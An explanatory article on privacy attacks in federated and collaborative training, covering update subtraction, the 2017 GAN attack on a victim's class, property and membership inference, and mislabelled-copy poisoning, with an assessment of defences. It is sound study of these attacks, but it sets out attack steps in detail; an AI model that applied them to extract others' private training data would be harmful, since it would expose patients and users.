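# Protecting honest clients from a malicious participant in collaborative training

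## What one participant can see and change in collaborative training

In collaborative training, several parties train one machine-learning model on all their data without sharing that data with each other. The parties may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. In the most common form, federated learning, a central computer (the server) sends the current model to the participants (the clients). Each client trains the model for a while on its own data, and the server merges the results into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

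The reasons for not pooling data vary. A next-word predictor for a phone keyboard learns best from what people actually type, which includes passwords and private messages. Hospitals and banks face confidentiality rules, and some organisations that would gain from a joint model are competitors. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists uses on personal devices and across organisations: word prediction and emoji suggestion on Android, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, models trained on the records of several hospitals, and fraud detection across banks.

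McMahan and colleagues argued for the scheme's privacy on the grounds that a client's message is computed from its data, so it can never contain more information than the data and will usually contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but a weak one, because the message could still contain nearly everything of interest. Their footnote gives the example of a simple model based on word counts, where the non-zero entries of a client's message show exactly which words the user typed. They also wrote that clients must place some trust in the server, and they left clients that send corrupted updates out of scope.

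### One round of federated averaging

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

Let $w_t$ be the global model at the start of round $t$, that is, the full list of parameters. A round then runs as follows. The server picks some clients and sends them $w_t$ with a training program. Each client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and takes a number of steps of the form

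$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $b$ is a small batch of its own data, $\ell$ is the loss on that batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It ends with a local model $w_{t+1}^k$ and returns it. The server takes the weighted average

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k,$$

in which $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round. The result is the next global model, and the cycle starts again. It is often easier to think in terms of the update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the change that client $k$ wants to make. The new global model is the old one plus the weighted average of the updates.

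Clients take many local steps to reduce communication. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, McMahan and colleagues reached 80% accuracy after 280 rounds. Ordinary training took 18,000 steps to reach the same accuracy, and in a federated system each step would have required a round of messages.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks works only if the networks start training from the same point. When the same group trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points and averaged them, the result was bad. When both models started from the same point, the average did better on the whole training set than either model alone. The server therefore gives clients a common starting point in every round by sending each of them the full current global model, which means that an attacker among the clients receives it too.

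### Cutting up the model, or doing without the server

In split learning, no client needs the whole model. A client runs its data through the first few layers of the network and sends the intermediate values to another party, which holds the remaining layers, finishes the computation and sends back the gradient with respect to those values. In a related case, a bank and a retailer that know different things about the same customers exchange intermediate results instead of parameters. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) warns that the intermediate values can in general reveal information about the raw data.

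Peer-to-peer training has no server. Each client keeps its own copy of the model, takes a local step, and then averages its parameters with those of a few neighbours. There is no single global model at any moment, although the copies can converge on the same solution. Without a server to mix the updates, a client knows its neighbours' parameters and can therefore work out their individual updates, as Zhang and Wang (2021) point out in *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning*.

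### What a client receives and what it controls

In federated averaging, a client receives the global model in every round it joins. The client can copy each version of the model, run it on any input and inspect every parameter, but it does not see any other client's update.

A client controls the update it sends. The server is supposed to receive the result of running a particular training program on real data, but it receives only a list of numbers and cannot check them against the client's private data. A client can therefore skip the training and send numbers chosen for their effect. If the server uses the $n_k$ that the client reports, the client can also overstate it to gain more weight in the average. A plain average does not limit the size of any single update, so one large enough update can move the result anywhere.

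The threat from a single malicious participant depends on how many clients there are and how often each one takes part. Avent and colleagues distinguish training among organisations, typically 2 to 100, from training among devices, where the server may draw 50 to 5,000 phones per round from a population of millions or billions. An organisation can usually join every round, while a phone may join only once. They conclude that an adversary with a single client may be insignificant among phones but have an enormous impact among organisations.

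### Subtracting one's own share

A client that sees two successive global models can learn more than either model contains by itself. The difference between them is the average of all the updates in the round. The client knows its own update, so it can take that out. With $m$ clients of equal weight, client $k$ computes

$$\sum_{i \neq k} \Delta_i = m\,(w_{t+1} - w_t) - \Delta_k .$$

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) based the attacks in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* on this subtraction. Zhang and Wang write it as an equation, with the opposite sign because their server subtracts updates from the model.

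If three clients training a one-parameter model send updates of 1, 2 and 3, the server averages them and raises the parameter by 2. The first client sees this rise, multiplies it by three to get 6, and subtracts its own 1 to get 5, the sum of the other two updates. It cannot tell whether those updates were 2 and 3, 0 and 5, or −4 and 9.

Suppose there are only two clients, the parameter again rises by 2, and the first client's update is again 1. The two updates must add up to 4, so the first client can tell that the other sent 3. Similarly, if two of three clients work together, they can subtract both their updates to find the third. *VFEFL* (2025), a scheme that encrypts the clients' models, also needs at least two honest clients for its security. Encrypting the messages could not remove this condition, because the leak is in the result, which every client is supposed to get.

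If clients have unequal weights, the arithmetic is the same, except that the attacker must know or guess the total $n$ and obtains a weighted sum. In a real model, the attacker does the subtraction separately for each of perhaps millions of parameters, so the sum can reveal much more than the single 5 in the example. Language models, for instance, usually have a separate row of parameters for each word in the vocabulary, and Melis and colleagues note that a batch of text changes only the rows of the words that occur in it. A sum over several clients still shows which words at least one of them used. The sum mainly hides whose data it is, so the attacker may learn that someone in the group has a certain kind of data without being able to tell who.

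Attempts to reconstruct data from the aggregated model become much less successful as the number of clients and the size of their batches grow, according to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026), a recent survey of collaborative learning.

Rare participation also helps, because the subtraction needs two *successive* models. Daly and colleagues give figures for an English language model trained in Google's older system for its Android keyboard. One device could take part in at most 8 of 5,000 rounds, at least 561 rounds apart, and each round combined 6,500 devices. The difference between two models that one phone received would therefore mix more than 3.6 million contributions. Somebody who controlled a large pool of phones could still collect successive models, as could a hospital in a group of five that takes part in every round.

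In Google's newer keyboard system, phones upload their training data once, in encrypted form, and the training runs on servers inside trusted execution environments. These are protected hardware that hides its contents from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. A phone never receives the intermediate models or computes an update, so a malicious participant cannot perform the subtraction, but they can still choose what data to upload. Daly and colleagues have used the system for models of up to 10 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current language models.

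Zhang and Wang propose a remedy that keeps the usual roles of server and clients. The server sends each client a randomly compressed version of the parameters and changes the compression every round, so that a client can no longer work out the updates from the difference between two versions. They concede that a malicious client may still be able to attack using the parameters themselves, but they consider such attacks much less effective.

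### Kinds of adversary and kinds of harm

The server cannot detect the client that subtracts, because that client trained as instructed, sent a correct update and merely kept some files. Cryptographers call such a participant honest-but-curious, or semi-honest, because it follows the protocol but tries to learn about others from what it receives. A malicious client, often called "Byzantine" in the distributed systems literature, departs from the protocol in any way that serves it. In the scheme of Avent and colleagues, both kinds of client can inspect every message the server sends them, but only a malicious client can tamper with the training.

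Some participants fall between honest-but-curious and malicious. *SoK* (2024), a survey of verifiable training among institutions, describes one such participant, a "forger", who may supply false data but otherwise follows the protocol. Melis and colleagues describe a roughly similar attacker. It trains its local copy of the model on a second task, recognising some trait in the data, and uploads the resulting gradients, so that the shared model learns to separate data with the trait from data without it. The other clients' updates then reveal the trait more clearly. Melis and colleagues still class this attacker as honest-but-curious in the cryptographic sense, because that definition constrains a protocol's messages but not its inputs. Judged by the training procedure, which prescribes the task, the attacker has cheated, so "malicious" is the better word.

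The distinction matters because a cryptographic proof of security against honest-but-curious clients typically shows that they learn nothing beyond the protocol's output. In collaborative training that output is the global model, and the attacker just described has changed what the global model reveals. So the victim's data can leak even if the proof is correct. When a protocol is described as "secure against honest-but-curious clients", it is worth checking whether that description allows for false inputs.

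The damage that a client can do comes in different kinds as well, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

- **Loss of privacy.** The attacker learns something about another client's data. It may find out whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference), detect a trait such as a medical speciality in the reviews someone wrote, or reconstruct the data themselves.
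- **Hidden corruption.** The model works normally except on inputs that the attacker has chosen. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. Such a planted behaviour is a backdoor.
- **Failure of training.** The model becomes inaccurate for everybody, or the run cannot finish. *VFEFL* includes in its threat model a client that submits incorrect encrypted values so that decryption fails.

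An honest-but-curious client can cause only the first of these harms. A malicious client can cause all of them, and it can also tamper with training to improve its spying, as with the extra task. Some of these harms are easier to notice than others. The server sees a collapse in accuracy as soon as it tests the model, but a backdoor can pass that test because the attacker designs it to leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. The server can't detect a client copying models and subtracting updates, because doing so leaves no trace.

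Avent and colleagues add that corruption and failure lie on a continuum. For example, an attack might lower accuracy for all but a small group of clients, which is partly corruption and partly failure.

### Differential privacy and secure aggregation

Two techniques come up in almost every privacy claim about collaborative training. The first, differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on how much one unit of data can change what an algorithm releases. A randomised algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

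$$P[A(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

Roughly, adding or removing one unit must not make any outcome more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, with $\delta$ as a small allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, so the output reveals almost nothing about the unit. The usual way to get such a guarantee in federated averaging is to shrink any update above a fixed size and add random noise to the combined result before releasing it. The client in the earlier example can still subtract, but it now gets 5 plus an unknown amount of noise.

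The values used in practice vary widely. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty keyboard language models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69, and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. The lower value of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to a factor of 2.7 and the higher to a factor of about 880,000. With the higher value, an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance without somebody's data could have an 88% chance with it. This is the worst case the formula permits, and real leakage may be far smaller, but the formula alone guarantees little at that end of the range.

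The guarantee also depends on whether $D$ and $D'$ differ in a single record, such as one message or one scan (record level), or in everything that one client holds (user level). User-level privacy is stronger because a client usually contributes many records and their effects add up. With $\delta = 0$, a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 becomes 10 for a group of a hundred records, and the factor of 1.1 becomes about 22,000. Melis and colleagues note that record-level privacy limits membership inference but does not prevent an attacker from detecting a trait that many of a client's records share. User-level privacy would limit every attack in their paper, but when they tried it with their small groups of participants, the model failed to train.

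Secure aggregation, the second technique, is a cryptographic protocol in which each client submits its update in a protected form and the server learns only the sum of all the updates. In the example with updates of 1, 2 and 3, the server would see only 6.

Their designers had different adversaries in mind. Cryptographers developed secure aggregation for federated learning to protect against an honest-but-curious server, which runs the agreed program but studies whatever it receives. Secure aggregation was not designed to hide the sum from clients, who need the new global model to continue training, so the first client in the example can still work out its 5.

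Differential privacy protects against anyone who reads the released result, which in federated learning includes the other clients as well as the eventual users of the model. Its standard central form assumes an honest server, which sees the data or updates before it adds the noise. In a variant called distributed differential privacy, the clients add the noise themselves and then combine their updates through secure aggregation, to protect them from an honest-but-curious server as well.

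Neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy is designed to check whether an update is genuine. Basic secure aggregation hides a malicious client's crafted update from the server along with the honest clients' updates. Differential privacy limits the size of each update, which restricts an attack only to the extent that it depends on sending a large one.

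## The 2017 attack that made a victim reveal a private class of images

*Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning* (Shokri and Shmatikov, 2015) proposed a system in which clients protect their data by sending only part of each update, a year before the term "federated learning" appeared. A client downloads parameters from the server, makes one training pass over its own data, and uploads the changes to a small share of the parameters, such as those that changed most. The server adds these changes to the global model instead of averaging them. In the most accurate variant, the clients take turns, so each starts from a model that already contains the previous client's changes.

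Sharing only a small fraction of the parameters barely reduced accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 handwritten digits, Shokri and Shmatikov reported 98.71% accuracy with 1% of the parameters shared and 99.14% with 10%. Training on the pooled data gave 99.17%, and a client training alone on its 600 images reached 93.16%.

The small share could still leak something, so they added differential privacy. Each client limits the size of every change, adds random noise, and uploads only changes above a threshold. Shokri and Shmatikov split the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ equally among the parameters a client may upload and reported their results by budget *per parameter*, which makes the privacy protection look much stronger than it is. The network for MNIST had 105,506 parameters, so a budget of 10 per parameter, with all of them uploaded, comes to a total $\varepsilon$ of about a million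 for a single pass over the data. That total allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$, so it guarantees no meaningful privacy.

They also assumed that every client is at worst honest-but-curious. For their example, medical institutions training an image classifier together, they thought this reasonable.

### Turning the shared model against the victim

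Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, dropped that assumption. Their attacker trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of neural networks with opposed goals. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between the two on the objective

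$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))] .$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise this quantity, by scoring real images high and generated ones low, and adjusts the generator's parameters to lower it. The generator never receives a real image and improves only through the discriminator's feedback on its output. Hitaj and colleagues compare it to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's memory.

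The discriminator must be trained on real images, and in collaborative training the victim does this. Each time the victim trains the global model on its private data, it improves a network that the attacker can download.

Suppose the victim holds images of classes $a$ and $b$, say 3s and 1s. The attacker holds only 1s, declares a further class $c$, and wants to know what class $a$ looks like. The clients first train normally until the model is reasonably accurate. Then the following cycle repeats:

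1. The victim downloads the global model, trains it on its 3s and 1s, and uploads its changes.
2. The attacker downloads the new model and keeps a frozen copy as its discriminator. It trains its generator to produce images that this copy assigns to class $a$.
3. The attacker generates a batch of these imitation 3s, labels them $c$, and mixes them into its own data.
4. The attacker trains its local model on that data and uploads the changes.

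Steps 1 and 2 would already work as a passive attack. The false labels in steps 3 and 4 make the victim reveal more. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $a$ for one of the victim's 3s. The usual loss is $-\log p_a$, and its derivative with respect to the network's raw score for class $a$ is $p_a - 1$. If the model is already 99% sure, the derivative is −0.01 and the victim's training barely changes the model. Once the attacker has taught the model that things resembling 3s belong to $c$, the probability might drop to 60%. The derivative is then −0.4, forty times as large. The victim's next update therefore changes the model much more to separate real 3s from the imitations, using details that the imitations lack. According to *Key Protected Classification for Collaborative Learning* (2019), over many rounds this forces the victim to release more and more detailed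 information about the class.

The attacker otherwise follows the protocol, waiting its turn, uploading the agreed share of parameters and adding the agreed noise. It needs to see only the global model, not the victim's update, so encrypting the updates would not stop it. Later attackers adapted the method to split learning.

### Digits and faces

An attacker could instead wait for the finished model and try model inversion, an older technique that adjusts an image until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. Hitaj and colleagues tried this on a convolutional network, the standard type for images, trained on all 60,000 MNIST training digits. The resulting images were unclear, because such a network confidently classifies many patterns that people can't recognize. A GAN trained alongside the same kind of network produced clear digits.

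The collaborative experiments on MNIST used two clients, a victim holding the digits 0 to 4 and an attacker holding 5 to 9. The researchers gave the network an eleventh output for the attacker's false class. They tried the attack with the clients exchanging the whole model, with uploads cut to 10%, and with both uploads and downloads cut to 10%. The attacker obtained images of the victim's digits each time. The evidence is mostly visual. The paper prints each generated image below the closest training image.

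The second dataset was the AT&T collection of 400 small greyscale photographs, ten each of 40 people. When two clients held 20 people each, the attacker reconstructed the targeted face. The researchers considered the reconstructions good, though some were noisy, especially when clients uploaded few parameters and the model was poor. They then gave each of 40 honest clients the photographs of one person and added the attacker as a 41st client with no data. The attacker trained only on its own generator's output and still reconstructed a victim's face when clients exchanged the whole model, even with differential privacy switched on.

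To measure the effect of the false labels, the researchers compared the full attack with one that only trains a generator on the downloaded models. After only 50 passes per client, the images of 0s and 3s were visibly sharper with the false labels. The generator started to give good results once the global model was about 80% accurate.

For the noise experiments, Hitaj and colleagues used Shokri and Shmatikov's own code, with privacy budgets of 100 and 10 per parameter. Training took longer, but the attack worked. At a budget of 0.01, the attack failed on both datasets because the model learned nothing that the generator could learn from. They conclude that the attack works whenever the model learns, but their experiments support this only for very weak privacy guarantees. Even 0.01 per parameter, with every parameter uploaded, adds up to an $\varepsilon$ of more than 1,000 per pass. They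 mention that newer methods could bring $\varepsilon$ down to a single digit and argue that their attack would still work, but they did not test this.

### How far "fundamentally broken" holds

The paper's abstract calls decentralised deep learning "fundamentally broken", which is a strong claim to base on a system where clients take turns and the server adds each contribution in full. In federated averaging with $m$ equal clients, the attacker's update makes up only $1/m$ of the result, and the honest clients who hold real data keep counteracting its effect on the model.

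Wang, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, tried the attack on the AT&T faces with 20 clients and averaging. The generator did not converge. The global model's accuracy dropped sharply and fluctuated, which a server monitoring accuracy would detect. By contrast, Hitaj and colleagues had found that the false labels made learning faster. Wang and colleagues were promoting a rival attack by a malicious server, so they had little reason to tune this one.

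A more systematic test came from Huang, Lei and Xiang (2023), in *Mitigating Cross-client GANs-based Attack in Federated Learning*, who found that the attack often survives averaging. They varied the number of clients and the share that the server selects for each round, and counted the rounds until the attacker had recognisable images:

| Share selected per round | 10 clients | 50 clients | 100 clients | 200 clients |
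|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 77 | 393 | failed |
| Half | 50 | 89 | 120 | failed |
| 30% | 95 | 72 | 110 | 198 |
| 10% | 149 | 211 | 188 | 320 |

When the server selects fewer clients, the attacker takes part less often but has more weight when it does. The limit seems to be about 100 clients per round. The attack succeeded, slowly, when all of 100 clients took part in every round, and failed when the server drew 100 out of 200. Google's keyboard model uses 6,500 phones per round, which is far above that limit, while a consortium of hospitals is well below it.

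Wang and colleagues also objected that the attacker needs an extra output in the shared network, which no client could add by itself. The objection is fair for the original experiments, where the researchers built in the eleventh output. Huang and colleagues describe a version that needs no extra output, because the attacker falsely labels the imitations as a class it already holds.

Hitaj and colleagues wrote in an early version of their paper that there was "no possibility of a remedy" under their assumptions, but Huang and colleagues found remedies for MNIST. Discarding 90% of each update did not stop the attack, which agrees with the 2017 results and is evidence against partial sharing as a privacy measure. Adding strong noise stopped the attack but lowered accuracy from about 99% to 93.8%. Limiting the values in each update to 0.1 also stopped it and left accuracy at 97%. The server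 must impose this limit, since a malicious client would not, and an honest server can do so if it sees the individual updates. Huang and colleagues' own proposal kept accuracy at about 98.5%. The server averages the *outputs* of the clients' models, rather than their parameters, and trains a new model to imitate the result, which gives any one client less control over the new model. To do this, the server must see every client's model separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

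### What differential privacy had promised

The early version also called differential privacy "utterly futile" against the attack. The later version concedes that the attack does not violate differential privacy. Shokri and Shmatikov's guarantee covered single records, but the attacker recovers what a class looks like without recovering any single record.

If a client holds ten photographs of Alice, record-level privacy limits how much any one of them can affect what the client sends. Removing one photograph makes little difference to what the model learns about Alice's face, because the other nine show it too. The system can therefore meet this guarantee for every photograph and still reveal her face. Hitaj and colleagues accept that user-level privacy would stop their attack, though they did not know how to build a practical system with it.

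The noise failed both because the guarantee protected the wrong unit and because, at the values of $\varepsilon$ in these experiments, it was too weak to protect even that unit.

### Is a class a secret?

Melis and colleagues dispute that the attack shows a privacy violation, because a useful classifier has to reveal what its classes look like. They argue that to show a violation, an attacker must learn more about the training data than about other members of the same class. They see no evidence that the GAN can do this, or that it can tell a training image from any other image of the class. A generated 9 resembles the victim's 9s because all 9s look alike. When they produced GAN images from a model that classifies photographs by gender, they got a generic female face, which reveals nothing about whether any particular woman was in the data. Huang and colleagues also found that the original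 images were hard to infer from the generated ones on CIFAR-10, where pictures in one class vary much more than digits do.

Melis and colleagues add that the active attack needs one client to hold all the data for the targeted class, and that they know of no real deployment where this is the case. The survey *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2020) also considers the assumption less practical for federated learning.

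Hitaj and colleagues acknowledge that their result "may or may not be considered a privacy violation" and give examples. If the victim holds ordinary medical records, the attacker gets generic imitations and may learn nothing of interest. If all the victim's patients have cancer, the attacker gets imitation records that all show cancer, and so learns something about the victim's data. If the images are of Alice, the attacker may not recover her exact face but can find out that she wears glasses. When Huang and colleagues repeated the attack on the AT&T faces, their images preserved traits such as glasses, although they picked the best matches by eye.

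The objection is right about digits, and it refutes the claim that the attack recovers training data. It is weaker for the experiment with 41 clients, where each class was one person. Alice would still object to an attacker learning what her face looks like, even if the attacker didn't learn which photographs she had supplied. But a face recogniser that can identify Alice must contain some information about her face, whatever the training method. Clients who want to keep what a class looks like secret should not help train a classifier for it that everyone else receives.

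The conditions for a damaging attack also tend not to occur together. A class is most likely to be personal and to belong to a single client when each client is one person with a phone, but such systems tend to have thousands of clients per round, and averaging over that many defeats the attack. Among a few organisations, the attacker has enough influence, but several of them will usually hold examples of the same class. The attack therefore matters most for small groups in which one member has distinctive data, for example because it is the only clinic that treats a certain condition.

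### Whether central training would be safer

Hitaj and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that collaborative learning is less desirable than the central training it is meant to replace. Their reason is that clients in central training have to trust the operator, whereas in collaborative training any user may violate any other user's privacy without the operator's involvement. Their hypothetical example is an ordinary user who targets a celebrity or a politician.

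This argument is based on the number of possible attackers, without considering how much each of them gets. A central operator holds every raw record and, as Shokri and Shmatikov had pointed out, can keep the data indefinitely and may have to hand them over under a subpoena. A malicious client gets imitations of one class, and only under the conditions above. "Any user" is also too strong. Because the attacker chooses a label rather than a person, it can target the politician only if it knows which label is the politician's and nobody else holds data for that label.

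Collaborative training does, however, create a new kind of insider. Clients can audit or sue the operator, which is a single known organisation, but they may be unable to identify a malicious client. The attack also depends on a feedback loop in which the attacker sees the model, influences it, and sees it again after the victim has responded. Central training prevents this loop if it releases only the final model. Google's newer keyboard system also prevents it, because its phones never receive the intermediate models. A contributor to either system could still submit mislabelled data once and study the finished model, but could not keep refining the imitations against the victim's responses.

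## Inferring whose records and which traits are in other clients' data

The 2017 attack showed what a whole class looked like, and Melis and colleagues objected that any useful classifier has to reveal that. Their own attacks try to infer facts that a useful classifier need not reveal, such as whether a particular record was in another client's data (membership inference) or whether some of the data have a trait unrelated to the model's task (property inference). Both can hurt people. For example, if several hospitals train a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

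A client can attempt these inferences just by watching how the global model changes, or it can manipulate its updates or training data to make the other clients' records stand out. Several research groups tried both approaches on the same data. The smallest gain from manipulation was about four percentage points of accuracy, and the largest was an eightfold rise in the share of records identified.

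### Which words were in the batch

A text model's embedding layer has a row of parameters for each word. A batch changes only the rows for the words it contains, so a client that subtracts its own update from the combined update can list the words in the other clients' batches. If a model has a row for each location, the client can list the locations in those batches in the same way.

An attacker who knows the words of a review can test whether it was in the victim's data by keeping one word list per round and checking whether any single list contains all of the review's words. Melis and colleagues tried this with two clients on Yelp reviews of health services and on FourSquare data, where a record is the set of places one user visited in New York. The test never misses a true member, because all of its words must be on the list for its batch. But a large batch can happen to contain every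 word of a review that isn't in it. With batches of 32 reviews, 92% of the records the attacker flagged were real members, and with batches of 512 only 62% were. For the location records, the figure fell from 99% with batches of 100 to 62% with batches of 2,000.

These clients sent an update after every batch. In federated averaging, a client trains on all its data before sending an update, so the list covers its whole dataset and false alarms should be much more common.

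A smaller vocabulary gives the attacker less information, but it can also make the model useless. Cutting the FourSquare vocabulary from 30,000 locations to 1,000 reduced the attacker's precision from 91% to 52%, but the model, which was supposed to predict users' gender, then did no better than guessing.

### Recognising a trait in an update

Photographs leave no word list, so the attacker trains a classifier to recognise what an update looks like when the underlying data have the trait. For this it needs its own examples with and without the trait. In every round it does the following:

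1. It computes one gradient of the current global model on a batch of its examples with the trait, and another on a batch without it.
2. It stores both gradients with the labels "trait" and "no trait".
3. It subtracts its own update from the change in the global model, which leaves the other clients' combined update.

Once the attacker has enough labelled gradients, it trains an ordinary classifier on them and applies the classifier to the updates from step 3. So far, the attacker has followed the protocol exactly.

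The method works because a neural network learns features that its task does not require. Melis and colleagues found that in a model trained to classify faces by gender, the early layers grouped the photographs by race and only the later layers grouped them by gender. A layer's gradient depends on the values passing through it, so the updates contain information about these unneeded features.

The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that the attacker's classifier gives a higher score to a random batch with the trait than to a random batch without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. When two clients trained a gender classifier on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 photographs, the attacker recognised batches of black people's faces with an AUC of 1.0, even though race and gender are almost uncorrelated in that dataset (−0.005).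 Across 16 combinations of task and trait, the lowest AUC was 0.91.

Those batches consisted entirely of photographs with the trait, which makes the trait easier to detect. In a harder test on FaceScrub, a dataset of named people's faces, the attacker looked for one person who appeared in only half of a batch. The AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. Yelp reviewers were easier to detect, with an AUC above 0.95 for each of them even when that reviewer had written only 30% of the batch.

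The attacker can also see when a trait appears. In one experiment, a third client joined after 250 rounds with photographs of a particular person, and the attacker's score rose almost immediately from near 0 to near 1. Timing can partly reveal whose data it is, which the sum of updates normally hides. If a face appears just as a new client joins, it probably came from that client. Otherwise the attacker needs outside information, such as which participant knows the person in the picture.

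Two simple remedies did little to stop the attack. When clients shared only 10% of each update, the AUC for guessing where a text's author came from fell from 0.93 to 0.84. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, made the attack stronger because it forces the network to spread information over more features. The AUC reached 0.99 at the highest dropout settings.

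### Adding a second training objective

The active version is the attack with an extra task from the discussion of honest-but-curious clients. The attacker attaches a second output to its local copy of the model and trains it on examples that carry two labels, one for the shared task and one for the trait. Its loss is

$$L = (1-\beta)\, L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, L_{\text{trait}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the trait matters. The extra output stays with the attacker, but both outputs depend on the same earlier layers, and the attacker uploads the changes to those, which is how the second task affects the shared model.

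Melis and colleagues tested this on FaceScrub with a person whose photos made up half of a single batch. The AUC rose with $\beta$ from its value for the passive attack, where $\beta = 0$. (The formula printed in their paper swaps the two weights, which doesn't fit the experiment.) They ran this test with only two clients, so the attacker supplied half of everything that entered the model. The extra task may not work as well when the attacker supplies a tenth.

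In all their tests with more clients, the attacker was passive. These tests used 4 to 30 participants, each sending the gradient of one batch, and only the victim and the attacker had data with the trait. On the face photographs, the AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants and declined with more. Some review authors remained easy to recognise with 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

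The results are weakest in the setting closest to real federated learning. With federated averaging and three or five clients, the attacker tried to detect a person who appeared in 80% of the victim's photographs. This worked for two people and failed for two others. The paper is good evidence that updates reveal traits nobody meant to share, but much weaker evidence that a client can reliably find a chosen trait in a large federation.

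### Pushing the loss up to see who pushes it down

The vocabulary test for membership only works on models with an embedding layer. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) presents a membership test for any network trained by gradient descent. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on each training record, which pushes the gradient for that record towards zero but does not directly do so for records outside the training set. A client can therefore compute the gradient for a target record on several saved versions of the global model, and a small gradient suggests that somebody trained on the record. In practice, the attacker trains a separate neural network to infer membership from the gradients, the loss and the model's outputs.

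The active version provokes a response. Before uploading, the attacker changes its parameters by

$$w \leftarrow w + \gamma \nabla \ell(w; x),$$

where $x$ is the target record and $\gamma$ the size of the step. This is an ordinary training step with the sign reversed, so it makes the model *worse* on $x$. If another client holds $x$, its next local training meets an unusually high loss on that record and pushes it down sharply. If nobody holds it, the loss stays high and tends to grow as the attacker repeats the step every round. The false labels in the 2017 attack exploited the same mechanism.

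Nasr and colleagues tested the attack with four clients, one of them malicious. Half of the tested records were members, so guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset and model | Client, passive | Client, active |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Texas hospital records | 62.4% | 66.4% |
| Online purchases | 65.8% | 69.8% |

Manipulation improved the client's attack by 3 to 5 percentage points. The paper's most striking figure, 92.1%, comes from a malicious *server* that cuts the victim off from the other clients' updates and also raises the loss. Even a passive server reached 85.1% on the same model, because it sees each client's update separately.

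The client's results depend on generous assumptions about what it already knows. To train its decision network for the hospital records, the attacker had 4,000 records it knew to be members, while each client held 8,000. A hospital would rarely know that much about its partners' patients. The researchers also built a version that needs no known members and tried it on finished models. There were also too few images to give each client its own, so the clients' image datasets overlapped. A member could be in several datasets, which probably made it easier to detect. The two lower rows of the table don't have this problem.

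The passive attack on AlexNet weakened quickly with more clients. Its accuracy was 89.0% with two clients, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. The paper's main results give 73.1% for four clients, but accuracy falls with each added client whichever figure is used.

### Why mislabelled copies expose a record

An attacker may not need to take part in training repeatedly. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) studied an attacker that adds some data to a pooled training set once and later queries the finished model. The attacker knows the target record and tries to determine whether the victim supplied it.

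The attacker adds copies of the record with a wrong label. Correctly labeled copies would make the model predict the correct label with high confidence whether or not the victim had the record, so the attacker could not distinguish the two cases.

The logic is easiest to see in a classifier that labels an input by a majority vote of the three most similar training examples. The attacker adds one copy of the victim's record with the right label, one copy with a wrong label, and a nearly identical example with the same wrong label. The label the classifier then gives the record reveals with certainty whether the victim's own copy is in the data. If it is, the three nearest examples are exact copies, two of them with the right label, so the classifier returns the right label. If it isn't, the three nearest are the attacker's, two of them with the wrong label, so the classifier returns the wrong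 label.

The same principle applies to neural networks, though less neatly. The false copies train the network to assign the record to another class, so the victim's correctly labelled record becomes an outlier with a large influence on the result. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a picture of a ship. Without false copies, the model's confidence in "ship" was 99.99% to 100% when it had trained on the picture and 99.98% to 100% when it hadn't, so the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. With 16 false copies, the ranges were 0.4% to 28.5% and 0% to 2.4% respectively, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on the picture.

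On CIFAR-10, eight mislabelled copies raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The training sets had 25,000 images, so the copies made up about 0.03% of the data.

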